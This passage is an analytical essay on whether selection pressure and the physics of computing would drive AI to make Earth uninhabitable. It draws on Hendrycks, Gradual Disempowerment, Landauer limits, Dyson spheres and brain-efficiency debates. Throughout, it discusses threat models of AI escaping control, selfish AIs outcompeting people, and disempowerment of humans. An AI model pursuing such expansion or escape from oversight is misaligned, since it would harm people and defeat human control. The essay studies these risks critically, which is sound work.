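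Petillo compares runaway machine parts to cancer cells, most of which the immune system suppresses. Elephants are a counterexample to any general law that control must fall behind as systems grow. They have many times as many cells as people, any of which might turn cancerous, but they don't get more cancer than people do. They have evolved better defences, including extra copies of a gene that stops damaged cells from dividing.

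Ellen can reply that elephants with better defences left more calves because those defences protected the elephants themselves, whereas a safeguard that protects people burdens the AI without helping it survive. She expects selection to remove such a safeguard, which she compares to a faulty immune system that kills healthy gut bacteria.

### One AI or many

Selection can eliminate AIs whose safeguards put them at a disadvantage only if AIs without those safeguards exist to replace them. If a single AI controlled the world, no rival would gain from its restraint. A commenter on *The Control Problem* expected a single AI to take control, and argued that if it cared about people, it would decide what happened on Earth instead of leaving that to selection.

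Ellen thinks there is no clear distinction between one AI and many. Even a single AI would be a population of parts spread across mines, power plants and data centres, and selection could act on the parts. It could also swap components and copy what it had learned between them, so it would lack the fixed boundary of a human body.

Selection acts on the parts of a single body, as cancer shows, but bodies also have ways to restrain it. Most of a person's cells can't leave descendants after the person dies, so a cell that stops doing its job gains nothing lasting. An AI could go further by letting no part copy itself and requiring a central authority to approve every new part. The parts would then have much less to compete over, though a variant could still spread by performing well on whatever the authority measured. When cancer kills someone, the cancer dies too and other people live on, but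 if a single AI lost control of its parts, there would be no healthy AI left to step in.

The case for selection is much stronger when there are many independent AIs. Nobody approves every copy, and an AI that devotes many resources to protecting people may lose out to one that doesn't. But this case doesn't depend on Landry and Ellen's claims about the limits of control, because even an AI fully able to protect people could face competitors that don't try to.

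### An AI that saw the drift coming

An AI that believed Ellen's argument and cared about people could try to avoid the problem, and the commenter on *The convergent dynamic we missed* suggested that it could move to biological hardware. Ellen replied that an AI made of something like living cells would no longer be artificial and might not have the abilities people imagine, while standardised parts of any other kind would still face the same selection. Under Petillo's post, Ellen accepted that the theory would apply only partly, or not at all, to bioengineered creatures that did an AI's work.

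Yen argues that carbon chips might be less toxic to living things than silicon ones, but that an AI using them could still reduce the supply of oxygen and water. Yen adds that it would still compete with people for resources, as people have outcompeted chimpanzees despite having very similar bodies. This is a fair point about competition for resources, but it would apply even if machines and people needed identical conditions.

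Dakara suggested other ways out. The AI could stop modifying itself, merge its subsystems, leave for a distant galaxy, or help people for twenty years and then destroy itself. Petillo replied that an AI that limited itself might lose out to one that somebody else had built without limits. Petillo also told another commenter that if an AI had already spread across the world, shutting it down might favour whichever parts were hardest to shut down. Both difficulties are real but depend on the circumstances.

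Petillo also asked at what point an AI that took such precautions would stop being a superintelligence. If it stops as soon as it makes itself safe, the theory is true partly by definition. The theory could still be a good warning about the machines people are likely to build, but it wouldn't show that every very capable AI must end up killing everyone.

### Nothing to trade

Landry also argues that machines would have no reason to leave people a protected zone. In Yen's summary, people would need a barrier between their environment and the machines', and only the machines would have the energy and materials to maintain it. The barrier could never fail, since a single hole could let in machines that copied themselves until no living thing was left. Landry holds that all human trade comes down to physical labour, intelligence and reproduction, so people could offer the machines nothing else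 in return. Machines would be better at labour and at thinking, and would have no use for human reproduction.

Economists would object that people could still trade with an AI that was better at everything. An AI with more valuable uses for its machines may pay people to do work that the machines could do faster, but the pay might not be enough to live on. Solar panels with 20% efficiency, placed on the 2,000 square metres of cropland that feed one person, would supply an average of 80 kilowatts, enough for about 80 AI chips drawing a kilowatt each. To earn a living, a person would have to do work worth more to the AI than the work of those chips. People could also live off land or shares they owned, but only while something enforced their property rights.

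Landry is therefore probably right that people couldn't secure their protection by working. But as a commenter on Yen's post pointed out, this is just the ordinary alignment problem. An AI that doesn't care about people won't protect them unless it gains something by doing so. The open question is whether anyone can build an AI that does care, and so would protect people without getting anything in return.

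Landry replied that caring depends on metabolism, and that agents' interests will converge if they draw energy from the world in the same way and eventually diverge if they don't. This generalisation is weak, because people poison rats despite sharing most of their metabolism, and spend large sums preserving cathedrals, which have no metabolism.

### Competing firms

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, made an economic version of the selection argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that competition between companies and between armies would favour selfish AIs, meaning AIs that spread at the expense of human interests. Companies build many different AIs, copy the ones that work and abandon the rest, which is all that natural selection requires. Companies that hand more decisions to AI also tend to beat those that don't. *Evolution is dumb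 and slow, right?* calls Hendrycks's claim "roughly right" but adds that selection would also favour whatever meets the machines' physical needs.

The philosopher Simon Friederich and a co-author who studies cultural evolution disagree with Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*. They point out that people who can plan ahead decide which AIs to copy, and may choose traits such as docility and obedience. Even a highly competitive market might therefore favour gentle AIs, much as breeders produced tame animals from wild ones. They agree with Hendrycks that "feral" AIs, which reproduce without human supervision, could be very dangerous.

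This is a good reply to the claim that markets will produce selfish AIs, but obedient AIs can also cause harm. An AI that faithfully served its company could damage the conditions other people need if doing so were profitable.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a related argument that doesn't require any AI to be selfish or to seize power. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people, and those that still do may fall behind. This argument resembles Landry's point about trade but doesn't depend on what the machines are made of.

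Suppose one automated company keeps its land and air fit for people and grows by 15% a year, while another ignores people's needs and grows by 20%. If they start at the same size, the second company will be more than eight times as large after 50 years. This version of the argument has two of the three things a proof would need. Companies differ in lasting ways, because they keep and imitate the practices that work, and these differences make some grow faster than others.

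Selection among machines does not limit how far errors can be corrected, because a government can fine a careless company until carelessness is unprofitable. Laws against pollution have often worked this way. Kulveit and colleagues worry that governments would lose their reasons to protect people once most of their revenue came from AI, and that competing countries would hesitate to slow their fastest-growing companies.

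## The best temperature for computing

Step 2 of the argument is that some surroundings are much better for computing than others. Writers who agree usually mean cold ones, because the minimum heat a computer releases when it erases a bit is proportional to the temperature. But cold objects shed heat very slowly, so a cold computer needs a lot of room.

### Why erasing a bit produces heat

A memory cell holding an unknown bit could be in either of two states. To erase the bit, a computer resets the cell to 0 whatever it held before, which leaves only one possible state. A system's entropy is Boltzmann's constant k (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) times the natural logarithm of the number of states it could be in, so erasing the bit lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2.

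By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy never falls, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. The usual way to add this entropy is to heat them, and at absolute temperature T, heat Q adds entropy Q/T. Setting Q/T equal to k ln 2 gives the minimum heat, Q = kT ln 2, which the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961.

Erasing one bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K (27 °C) and 9.6 × 10⁻²³ joules at 10 K (−263 °C). One joule can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits at the higher temperature and 10²² at the lower, or 30 times as many.

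Only hardware near the limit gets this advantage. The laptop described earlier uses 5 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per operation, about 17 billion times the limit for erasing one bit at room temperature. One operation may erase many bits, but most of the energy goes into charging and discharging wires and switches. That energy doesn't fall thirtyfold when the temperature does. Reversible computing could avoid most erasures, but a machine would still have to erase bits to correct errors.

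### Cold chips on a warm planet

A chip running at 10 K in a building at 300 K needs a refrigerator to move its heat into the building. *Slysh haloes* (Garrett, 2026), a paper on where advanced civilisations might put their computers, gives the minimum work required. An ideal refrigerator uses work Q(Tₛ − T)/T to move heat Q from a chip at temperature T into surroundings at a higher temperature Tₛ.

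In this example the refrigerator uses 29 joules of work for every joule of heat it removes. Erasing a bit at 10 K releases 9.6 × 10⁻²³ joules of heat, and removing that heat takes another 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The total is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, the same as for erasing the bit at 300 K. The total is exactly the same at any chip temperature T, because Q plus the work equals QTₛ/T, and substituting Q = kT ln 2 gives kTₛ ln 2. Real refrigerators need more work than ideal ones, so in practice cooling the chip increases the total energy needed to erase a bit.

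The minimum energy therefore depends on the temperature at which the heat finally leaves, which on Earth is roughly that of the air or a nearby river. If an AI cooled the whole planet from 15 °C to 5 °C, its minimum energy per erasure would fall by only 3.5%.

Chips also benefit from cold because some materials lose all electrical resistance at low temperatures and stored bits become more reliable. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017), a paper on computing in the distant future, gives the chance of heat flipping a stored bit as proportional to e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the energy barrier between 0 and 1. If the barrier is 40 times kT at 300 K, this factor is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Cooling the same bit to 150 K reduces it to about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. But an AI could get these benefits from a freezer inside an ordinary building, without making the area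 around it unlivable.

### Radiators

Running a computer cold saves energy only where the surroundings are already cold. Away from the stars, the sky is at about 2.7 K, the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation left over from the early universe. To lose heat continuously in a vacuum without throwing material away, a computer needs a radiator. Each square metre of an ideal radiator emits σT⁴ watts, where T is its temperature in kelvin and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Halving the temperature cuts the emitted power to a sixteenth. At the Landauer limit, it also halves the heat from each erasure, so the radiator can support an eighth as many erasures per second. The erasure rate per square metre is therefore proportional to T³.

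| Radiator temperature | Bits erased per joule | Heat emitted per square metre | Bits erased per second per square metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 57,000 W | 5.9 × 10²⁴ |
| 300 K | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 460 W | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| 100 K | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 5.7 W | 5.9 × 10²¹ |
| 30 K | 3.5 × 10²¹ | 0.046 W | 1.6 × 10²⁰ |
| 10 K | 1.0 × 10²² | 0.00057 W | 5.9 × 10¹⁸ |

Cooling a computer from 300 K to 10 K allows 30 times as many erasures per joule but 27,000 times fewer per square metre of radiator. A computer that used a gigawatt, as a large data centre does, would need 2.2 square kilometres of one-sided radiator at 300 K and 1.8 million square kilometres, about the area of Libya, at 10 K.

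The difficulty of shedding heat at low temperatures counts heavily against AISafety.info's picture of an AI that chills the Earth nearly to absolute zero. At 10 K, the Earth's whole surface would radiate about 290 gigawatts, less than a tenth of the electrical power people use now. Roughly 47,000 gigawatts already leak out of the Earth's hot interior, enough to keep the surface at about 36 K even if the AI blocked all sunlight. Thin panels far from the Sun would be much easier to keep cold than the Earth.

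### A computer around a star

Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, calculated how much computing a Dyson sphere, meaning either a Dyson swarm or a solid shell, could do. If the star emits L watts from a surface at temperature T★, and the sphere radiates at temperature T, the most bits it can erase each second is

r = (4/3) × L/(kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T★).

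The middle term is the Landauer limit applied to all the star's light. The bracket is the largest share of that light that an engine could turn into work, about 95% for a sphere at 300 K around the Sun. The 4/3 appears because thermal radiation carries a third more entropy per joule than heat flowing into surroundings at the same temperature.

The formula describes an ideal machine. Its computers run at the Landauer limit, and it stores no energy, so all the energy it takes in must leave as heat. It receives no light from the rest of the sky. One-way optical devices called circulators stop it from radiating heat back onto the star. Wright was looking for physical limits and expects real machines to fall short of them.

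For a sphere around the Sun, the formula gives a limit of about 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second at 300 K and 5.3 × 10⁴⁸ at 10 K. The warmer sphere would have a radius of 1.7 astronomical units (AU), or 1.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The colder one would have a radius of about 1,550 AU and 810,000 times the area. If mass is proportional to area, computing grows only as the fourth root of mass, so doubling the computing rate takes 16 times as much material. Because the returns diminish so quickly, Wright expects even complete spheres to be fairly warm.

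When there is too little material to catch most of the star's light, moving it even closer to the star allows more computing. A panel moved from 1 AU to 0.1 AU gets 100 times as much sunlight and becomes about three times as hot. Each erasure takes about three times the energy, but the panel can do more than 25 times as many. According to Wright, a single satellite would do the most work at about 1.6 times the star's radius from its centre. Any real machine would melt there, so in practice the best distance is the closest at which the hardware can run without failing.

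Robert Bradbury proposed nesting several computing shells around a star like Russian dolls, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it. Wright shows that the extra shells add no computation at the Landauer limit. If the star's temperature is T★, an inner shell at temperature T₁ can do a number of erasures proportional to 1/T₁ − 1/T★, and an outer shell at T₂ can do a number proportional to 1/T₂ − 1/T₁. The total is proportional to 1/T₂ − 1/T★, which is what the outer shell could do alone.

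Nesting does help hardware that is far above the limit and uses the same energy per operation at any temperature. Each shell re-emits as heat all the energy it receives, so the next shell can use it again. By Wright's calculation, five shells from 1,000 K down to 10 K could do work equal to about 3.6 times the star's output. A single shell at 300 K already turns 95% of the light into work, so cooling it further would add only about 5%.

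### Cold machines far from the star

Garrett thinks a mature civilisation would compute in the cold instead. Sunlight weakens with distance, so without refrigeration a body 100 AU from the Sun settles at about 28 K, and one at 550 AU at about 12 K. Beyond about 900 AU, it would be cold enough even for niobium, a metal that superconducts only below 9.3 K.

Each square metre at 550 AU receives only about 0.005 watts of sunlight, so a panel there has only that much heat to get rid of, and the same thin sheet can collect the light and radiate the heat. Garrett assumes a film weighing 5 grams per square metre, similar to the membranes of existing solar sails. Moving all of humanity's power use, about 20 trillion watts, to machines at 12 K would then take 40 billion tonnes of film, a fifth of the mass of Halley's Comet. This excludes the processors and the supporting structure.

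At 300 K, by the same formula, the film would weigh only about 110,000 tonnes. Machines at 12 K could do 25 times as many erasures with the same power, but they would need about 390,000 times as much film. An AI that instead spread 40 billion tonnes of film near the Earth's orbit could do over 15,000 times as many erasures as it could with that film at 12 K, and would still use only about a fifty-millionth of the Sun's light.

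Garrett accepts Wright's scaling laws but disagrees about whether mass or energy would be scarcer. Hot machines close to the star do the most computing per kilogram, while cold machines do the most per joule. Garrett argues that a long-lived civilisation would care more about saving energy, because the savings build up over time and the outer parts of planetary systems have many small bodies to mine for material.

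But starlight isn't scarce until something catches most of it. Garrett calculates that a swarm just bright enough for existing surveys to detect around a Sun-like star 33 light years away would intercept about two ten-millionths of the star's light. The rest would go to waste, so an AI with a swarm that size would have no reason to economise on light. Garrett's argument works better for an AI that already catches nearly all its star's light, or that runs on a fuel such as hydrogen and can't replace what it burns.

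Distance also makes a computer slow. A signal takes more than six days to cross a swarm with a radius of 550 AU, which is a serious problem only when each step needs the results of the last. Garrett prefers small, dim stars partly because the cold zone is much closer to them. Around a star with 0.15% of the Sun's brightness, a body 21 AU away settles at 12 K, and a signal could cross a swarm of that radius in about six hours.

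### Moving outward or waiting

Bradbury had already applied the argument for cold to the galaxy as a whole, whose outer parts have less starlight to warm a computer. Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, suggest that advanced civilisations would migrate outward, which would help explain why nobody has found them. Far from the galactic centre, the temperature falls as the inverse square root of distance, so going twice as far out gives about 41% more computing per joule.

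Ćirković and Bradbury recognise that a lack of matter would limit this. In the model they use, the density of ordinary matter in the disc falls by a factor of e about every 10,000 light years, so there would be roughly 800 times less material at 130,000 light years from the centre than at 65,000. The gain in efficiency is also small for a computer that has already moved away from its star. Garrett estimates that an object in interstellar space settles at 3.5 to 4 K, so even cooling it to the 2.7 K background would increase the computing it gets from each joule by less than half.

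The migration argument also assumes that every advanced civilisation maximises the efficiency of its computing, which Ćirković and Bradbury call their most controversial assumption. They argue that more computing would help a civilisation whether it wanted pleasure or great achievements. But the extra computing could be useful without being worth a journey across the galaxy.

Sandberg and colleagues propose waiting for the universe to cool instead. As it expands, the temperature of the background radiation falls, and should settle at around 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K in about 1.4 trillion years. By the Landauer formula, a joule would then be enough to erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. They suggest that alien civilisations may have spread out, secured their resources and gone dormant until then.

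Even in a cold universe, a computer's own heat would keep it warmer than the background unless it ran slowly. If it cuts its power to a sixteenth, its temperature halves and it does an eighth as many erasures per second. Its fuel lasts 16 times as long, so it does twice as many erasures in total. But Sandberg and colleagues calculate that near the universe's final temperature, radiating away the entropy of one erasure would take about 10¹⁷ years. They consider 10⁻⁸ K more realistic. The universe should be that cold in about 270 billion years, and the Landauer formula still gives a nearly 300-million-fold gain at that temperature.

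Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that a computer can put its entropy into anything that isn't yet as disordered as its energy allows, not only into the background radiation. For example, an ideal engine running between a litre of water at 77 °C and another at 17 °C can power a computer that puts its waste heat back into the water, until both litres reach 47 °C. The water gains enough entropy for about 4 × 10²⁴ erasures. This number doesn't depend on the temperature of the sky, so waiting for the sky to cool would not increase it.

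In Bennett and colleagues' model, waiting helps only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every temperature difference within it. Even then, before waiting, it could seal some of the background radiation in a container and use that as another store. The cooling of the universe is therefore a reason to take control of matter early, even cold and inert matter, rather than go dormant. Bennett and colleagues warn that their simple model leaves out how thinly spread the radiation will become, which could undermine both sides' conclusions.

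They also correct a claim that cooling a computer always wastes energy. An ideal computer could recover the energy spent on cooling it when it warmed up again. Avoiding errors is therefore a reason to run computers cold now, even without a colder universe.

Another objection to waiting, raised in an answer to the LessWrong question *In physical eschatology, is aestivation a sound strategy*, is that an AI may need its results soon. An AI that values everything 10% less for each year of delay wouldn't wait longer than about 650 years, even for the full 10³⁰-fold gain. But Sandberg and colleagues argue that a civilisation able to pause itself might count only the time it experiences, in which case a trillion years could pass in an instant.

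### Looking for waste heat

A civilisation that used most of its star's light would have to release that energy as heat, which telescopes might detect. Astronomers have looked for this heat for decades, mostly in the mid-infrared, where objects at roughly 100 to 600 K are easiest to see. Lacki (2016) reports in *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* that a search of about 100,000 galaxies found none whose stars were mostly inside Dyson spheres. Project Hephaistos, a more recent survey of five million stars in our galaxy, found some candidates, but Garrett reports that follow-up observations suggest light from dusty background galaxies contaminates many of them.

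Lacki looked for much colder radiation, from galaxies that a civilisation had filled with tiny antennas. The antennas would absorb the starlight and release its energy at just above the temperature of the microwave background. None of the sources Lacki examined in a catalogue from the Planck space telescope had the right spectrum, which rules out such galaxies among about 3 million.

Smaller cold swarms around single stars could easily have escaped notice. Garrett thinks existing observations of nearby stars could reveal swarms releasing about 10²⁰ watts, five million times the power humanity uses, but nobody has yet searched the data for them. An alien AI running an industry much larger than ours would therefore still be invisible.

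These results are very weak evidence about what an AI would do. If only one galaxy in a billion ever produced a technological civilisation, a search of 3 million galaxies would probably find nothing, even if every civilisation built an AI that enclosed its galaxy. The absence of enclosed galaxies is evidence against the combined claim that civilisations are common, that they usually build AI, and that the AI escapes their control and expands without limit, but it doesn't show which part is wrong.

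### What an AI is short of

Omohundro's resource balance principle gives a way to choose between hot and cold. Suppose an AI needs a units of resources to supply each watt of power and b units to build each square metre of radiator. At the Landauer limit, the resources needed for a given rate of computing are proportional to aT + b/(σT³). The first term rises with temperature and the second falls, and the total is lowest when σT⁴ = 3b/a. At that temperature, the AI uses a third as many resources on radiators as on power.

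Even for a machine at the physical limit, the best temperature for computing depends on how much radiators cost relative to energy. If a square metre of radiator costs as much as a supply of 150 watts, the best temperature is about 300 K. For 10 K to be best, radiators would have to be about 810,000 times cheaper relative to energy, so that a square metre cost no more than a supply of 0.0002 watts.

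Other factors also affect the choice of temperature. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (Scharf and Witkowski, 2023) proposes extending the habitable zone, the range of distances from a star at which a planet could have liquid water, to "computational zones". These depend on how much computing the available matter can support, how much energy there is, and what the computer is built from. A zone may suit one kind of hardware but not another.

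If hardware uses far more energy per operation than the Landauer limit, and that amount is the same at any temperature, running it colder saves no energy. A hotter radiator needs less area to shed the same heat, so the best temperature is the highest the chips can tolerate, which is around 100 °C for most ordinary silicon.

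## How much better hardware could get

Whether an AI's computers would work best hot or cold depends partly on how close they could get to the Landauer limit. Today's chips use millions of times more energy than this limit. The more of that gap an AI could close, the more it would gain by replacing the hardware it starts with.

The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2022, does about 1.4 trillion 16-bit arithmetic operations per joule. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits cuts the energy per operation to a quarter. The table uses this rule to convert three figures to 8-bit operations.

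| Hardware | Operations per joule | Energy per operation |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 5.7 × 10¹² | 1.8 × 10⁻¹³ J |
| Estimated limit of conventional silicon | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ J |
| Landauer limit at 300 K, with ten erasures per operation | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ J |

The silicon figure comes from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). CMOS is the standard way of making chips. The figure is 207 times the energy efficiency of the H100, and the Landauer limit is about 30,000 times higher than that.

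Ho and colleagues estimated how small the energy losses from charging and discharging transistors and wires could become. They assumed that a transistor could switch reliably using 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit, and that a 4-bit operation would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors. The loss in a wire is proportional to its length and to the square of the voltage, so they also estimated how short the wires could get and how far the voltage could fall from today's 0.7 volts. With the middle value of each estimate, transistors and wires lose about the same amount. Their final estimate is uncertain by a factor of about five either way, so the remaining improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

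The efficiency of AI chips has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that rate silicon would reach the estimated limit about 21 years after the H100. Chips are still becoming more efficient. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that IBM's newest chip technology is up to 70% more energy-efficient than the version announced in 2021. Ten more improvements of that size would achieve the full 207-fold gain.

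In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) use Ho and colleagues' estimate that current chip technology could improve by about two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100. The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, allows more. They reason that an 8-bit operation turns two numbers into one, so it must erase about eight bits, which they round up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. That permits about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10¹³, which leaves room for roughly six and a half orders of magnitude of improvement.

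Ten erasures is optimistic for a conventional circuit, which loses information at every step of a multiplication, not just at the end. A chip would need some reversible computing even to get near this figure.

### Recycling the energy

Landauer considered a computer that never deleted anything, but thought its records would soon fill its memory. In 1973, Charles Bennett, a younger colleague at IBM, solved this problem by having the computer run each calculation backwards after finishing it (Quanta Magazine, 2025), as Omohundro's ideal machine would.

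Avoiding erasure alone would save very little energy in today's chips. A reversible chip also has to recover the energy stored on its wires. If a chip connects a wire straight to a fixed voltage, half the energy supplied turns into heat, however good the wire is. If the voltage rises gradually, less energy turns into heat, and taking twice as long halves the loss. The chip can recover most of the rest when the voltage falls again.

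The chip therefore has to run slowly. Hannah Earley of the London company Vaire told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts the power to a quarter, so two slow chips can do the work of one fast one on half the power. By the same rule, ten chips at a tenth of the speed would do the same work on a tenth of the power.

At recent prices, this would cost more than it saves. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. If a reversible chip had the same price and power use, buying a second one and running both at half speed would save $1,500 of electricity and add $30,000 to the hardware bill. The second chip would pay for itself only if a chip's lifetime energy bill were more than twice its price, so reversible computing suits an AI with cheap chips and scarce energy.

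In August 2025, Vaire tested a reversible chip called Ice River, which used around 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that it ran at 500 megahertz, about a quarter of the H100's speed. Vaire had focused mostly on the resonator, the part that passes energy back and forth. In eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy*, Earley said that the logic was simple and unoptimised, and that a second chip would aim to be competitive. Ice River shows that the principle works in ordinary silicon, but so far it has saved less energy than IBM did by shrinking its transistors.

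### Deep cold and tolerance of noise

Superconducting circuits save energy because their wires have no resistance. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, describes a superconducting memory that stores a bit in a tiny whirlpool of current and flips it using an estimated five times the minimum energy physics permits. The memory runs at −269 °C, about 4 degrees above absolute zero, so it needs a refrigerator. Its claimed energy advantage over today's chips is a million-fold, but if the refrigerator used 500 joules to remove each joule of heat, that would fall to about 2,000-fold.

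That would still be a much larger gain than conventional silicon has left. But a computer needs much more than one bit of memory, including logic and connections, and superconducting circuits tend to be bulky.

Analog computing saves energy by doing arithmetic directly with voltages and currents. The current through a resistor equals the voltage divided by the resistance, so a single component can multiply two numbers, one stored as a voltage and the other in the resistor. Joining two wires adds their currents. A digital chip needs hundreds of transistors for the same multiplication.

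Noise limits the precision of analog machines. If a signal consists of N electrons arriving at random, the number typically varies by about √N. Telling 256 levels apart, which is 8-bit precision, takes about 256², or 65,000, electrons. Each extra bit of precision takes four times as many electrons, while the energy for digital multiplication grows more slowly. Analog therefore uses less energy only at low precision, up to roughly 8 bits. That could suit AI well, because neural networks tolerate noise and developers can train them with 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers.

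### Is the brain close to the limit?

The brain is the best-known machine that computes with noisy, low-precision parts. In *Brain Efficiency*, a LessWrong post, Jacob Cannell argued that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the energy limit for a computer of its size. He also estimated that a 2021 AI chip needed about 300 watts to do a similar number of operations to the brain, which uses 10 watts.

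Cannell's case rests on two estimates. The first treats a wire, or the fibre of a nerve cell, as a row of pieces about a nanometre long, each of which must use a minimum amount of energy to pass a bit along. Sending a bit one millimetre would then take 10 to 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), which matches real chips, and all the brain's wiring would need 0.1 to 1 watt. The second treats a synapse, the connection between two nerve cells, as an 8-bit analog multiplier that needs about 100,000 charged particles for each operation, which adds another 0.1 to 1 watt. The real brain uses only about ten times these amounts.

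In the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, Yudkowsky objected that a synapse uses about 10,000 molecules to pass on each spike and then has to pump them back. He couldn't see how this could be close to optimal. Cannell replied that a synapse does much more than pass on one bit, since it also stores a connection strength, multiplies by it and adjusts it. Yudkowsky answered that none of this explained why it needed so many molecules.

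*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil, questions whether the multiplication has to be analog. An 8-bit digital multiplication erases at most 16 bits, so its theoretical minimum energy is almost 20,000 times lower than Cannell's analog figure. Moving information also has no minimum energy, since a hard drive full of data can drift through space forever without using any.

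The physicist Steven Byrnes explained in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* that real wires nevertheless lose so much energy because chips run them at the same voltage as transistors. A normal transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a wire could carry a clear signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Because the loss grows with the square of the voltage, the wires lose about 500,000 times as much energy as they have to. Avoiding this would take a new kind of switch or billions of microscopic voltage converters. Byrnes calls this "very hard but not impossible" and doesn't expect it soon.

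spxtr, a physicist who works on nanoelectronics, tested Cannell's wire estimate against an ordinary coaxial cable. A 100-metre cable carrying a one-watt signal could in theory transmit 160 billion bits a second and would lose 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, 200 times less than Cannell's lower figure. That kind of cable is far too thick to go on a chip. Cannell's defence is that better wires take up more room, and that the limits he had in mind apply only to conventional computers, which throw away the energy they use to represent each bit. He readily accepts that a reversible computer could use less energy than a brain.

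This concession settles most of the dispute. The critics are right about the physics, and Cannell may be right that machines built on today's principles won't beat the brain by much. If a modern chip needs 30 times the brain's energy for the same work, a 207-fold improvement would make silicon about seven times as efficient as the brain. But an AI with centuries to work on engineering wouldn't be limited to today's principles.

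Two physicists interviewed for a study of the brain's computing power also doubted that the brain is near the Landauer limit. Jess Riedel thought this very unlikely (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*, 2020), and David Wolpert pointed to the complicated machinery a nerve cell uses to send a single bit (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020). Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who organised the prize for checking Cannell's work, was sympathetic to it at first, but wrote in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* that the debate had left him "much more skeptical".

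### If living tissue were hard to beat

If Cannell's critics were wrong and nothing could think on much less energy than brain tissue, an AI pursuing efficiency might grow its hardware from living cells. These need water, oxygen, sugar and mild temperatures, so the AI would have a reason to keep conditions close to what people need. That would count against step 3 of the argument, although the AI might still take people's food.

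The AI might not choose living cells even then, because its main constraint could be sunlight rather than the energy delivered to the computer. Crops store around 1% of the sunlight that falls on them, while a good solar panel turns about 20% into electricity. A brain that needs 30 times less energy than a chip, but runs on crops, would therefore use only about a third less sunlight than the chip running on solar power. The AI would do better to feed the cells industrially made sugar, if the process were efficient enough.

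In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta gives a different reason why tissue might be hard to beat. A digital computer has to behave the same way despite variation in its parts, as long as each voltage stays within the range for a 0 or a 1. It therefore leaves nearly everything its materials could do unused, and it uses extra energy to stop their other properties from interfering. Chirimuuta compares this to signalling with an arm. A person who uses only two positions sends one bit, but could send much more by using many angles, as long as the viewer can tell them apart.

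Evolution had no need to make brains programmable or to let the same program run on other materials. According to Chirimuuta, brains could therefore use whatever chemistry their cells already had. The argument requires only that the brain be much more efficient than a general-purpose machine doing the same things, not that it be optimal.

Modern chips need many extra transistors so that they can run different programs. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 has about ten times as many transistors for each 16-bit multiplication as the arithmetic alone requires. An AI could eliminate many of the extra transistors by building chips that run only one program.

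Chirimuuta also concludes that human-like general intelligence won't be feasible on digital hardware, because simulating the brain's chemistry would take far too much energy. This may be true of a machine that has to copy the brain's processes, but AI systems already do much of the same work without copying them. Chirimuuta allows that such systems may have an "alien" kind of intelligence, which is enough for the argument about hardware.

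Digital AI could also compete with people despite a higher energy bill. Byrnes pointed out in the discussion of the prize that an AI using 1,000 times the power of a brain would still cost less per hour than a minimum-wage worker. Such an AI would use about 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Cannell replied that all the world's power would run only about 250 million of these machines. Efficiency matters much more to an AI making trillions of copies of itself than to one making a few million.

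### Fast, large or reliable

There is also no single best computer, because improving one property often makes another worse. Cannell estimates that a machine equivalent to the brain would need about 10 watts at the brain's speed of about a kilohertz, 10 kilowatts at a megahertz, and 10 megawatts at a gigahertz. An AI could therefore use 10 megawatts to run either one such machine at a million times the brain's speed or a million of them at the brain's speed. The million machines would have far more memory in total, but the single fast one would be better for a long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last.

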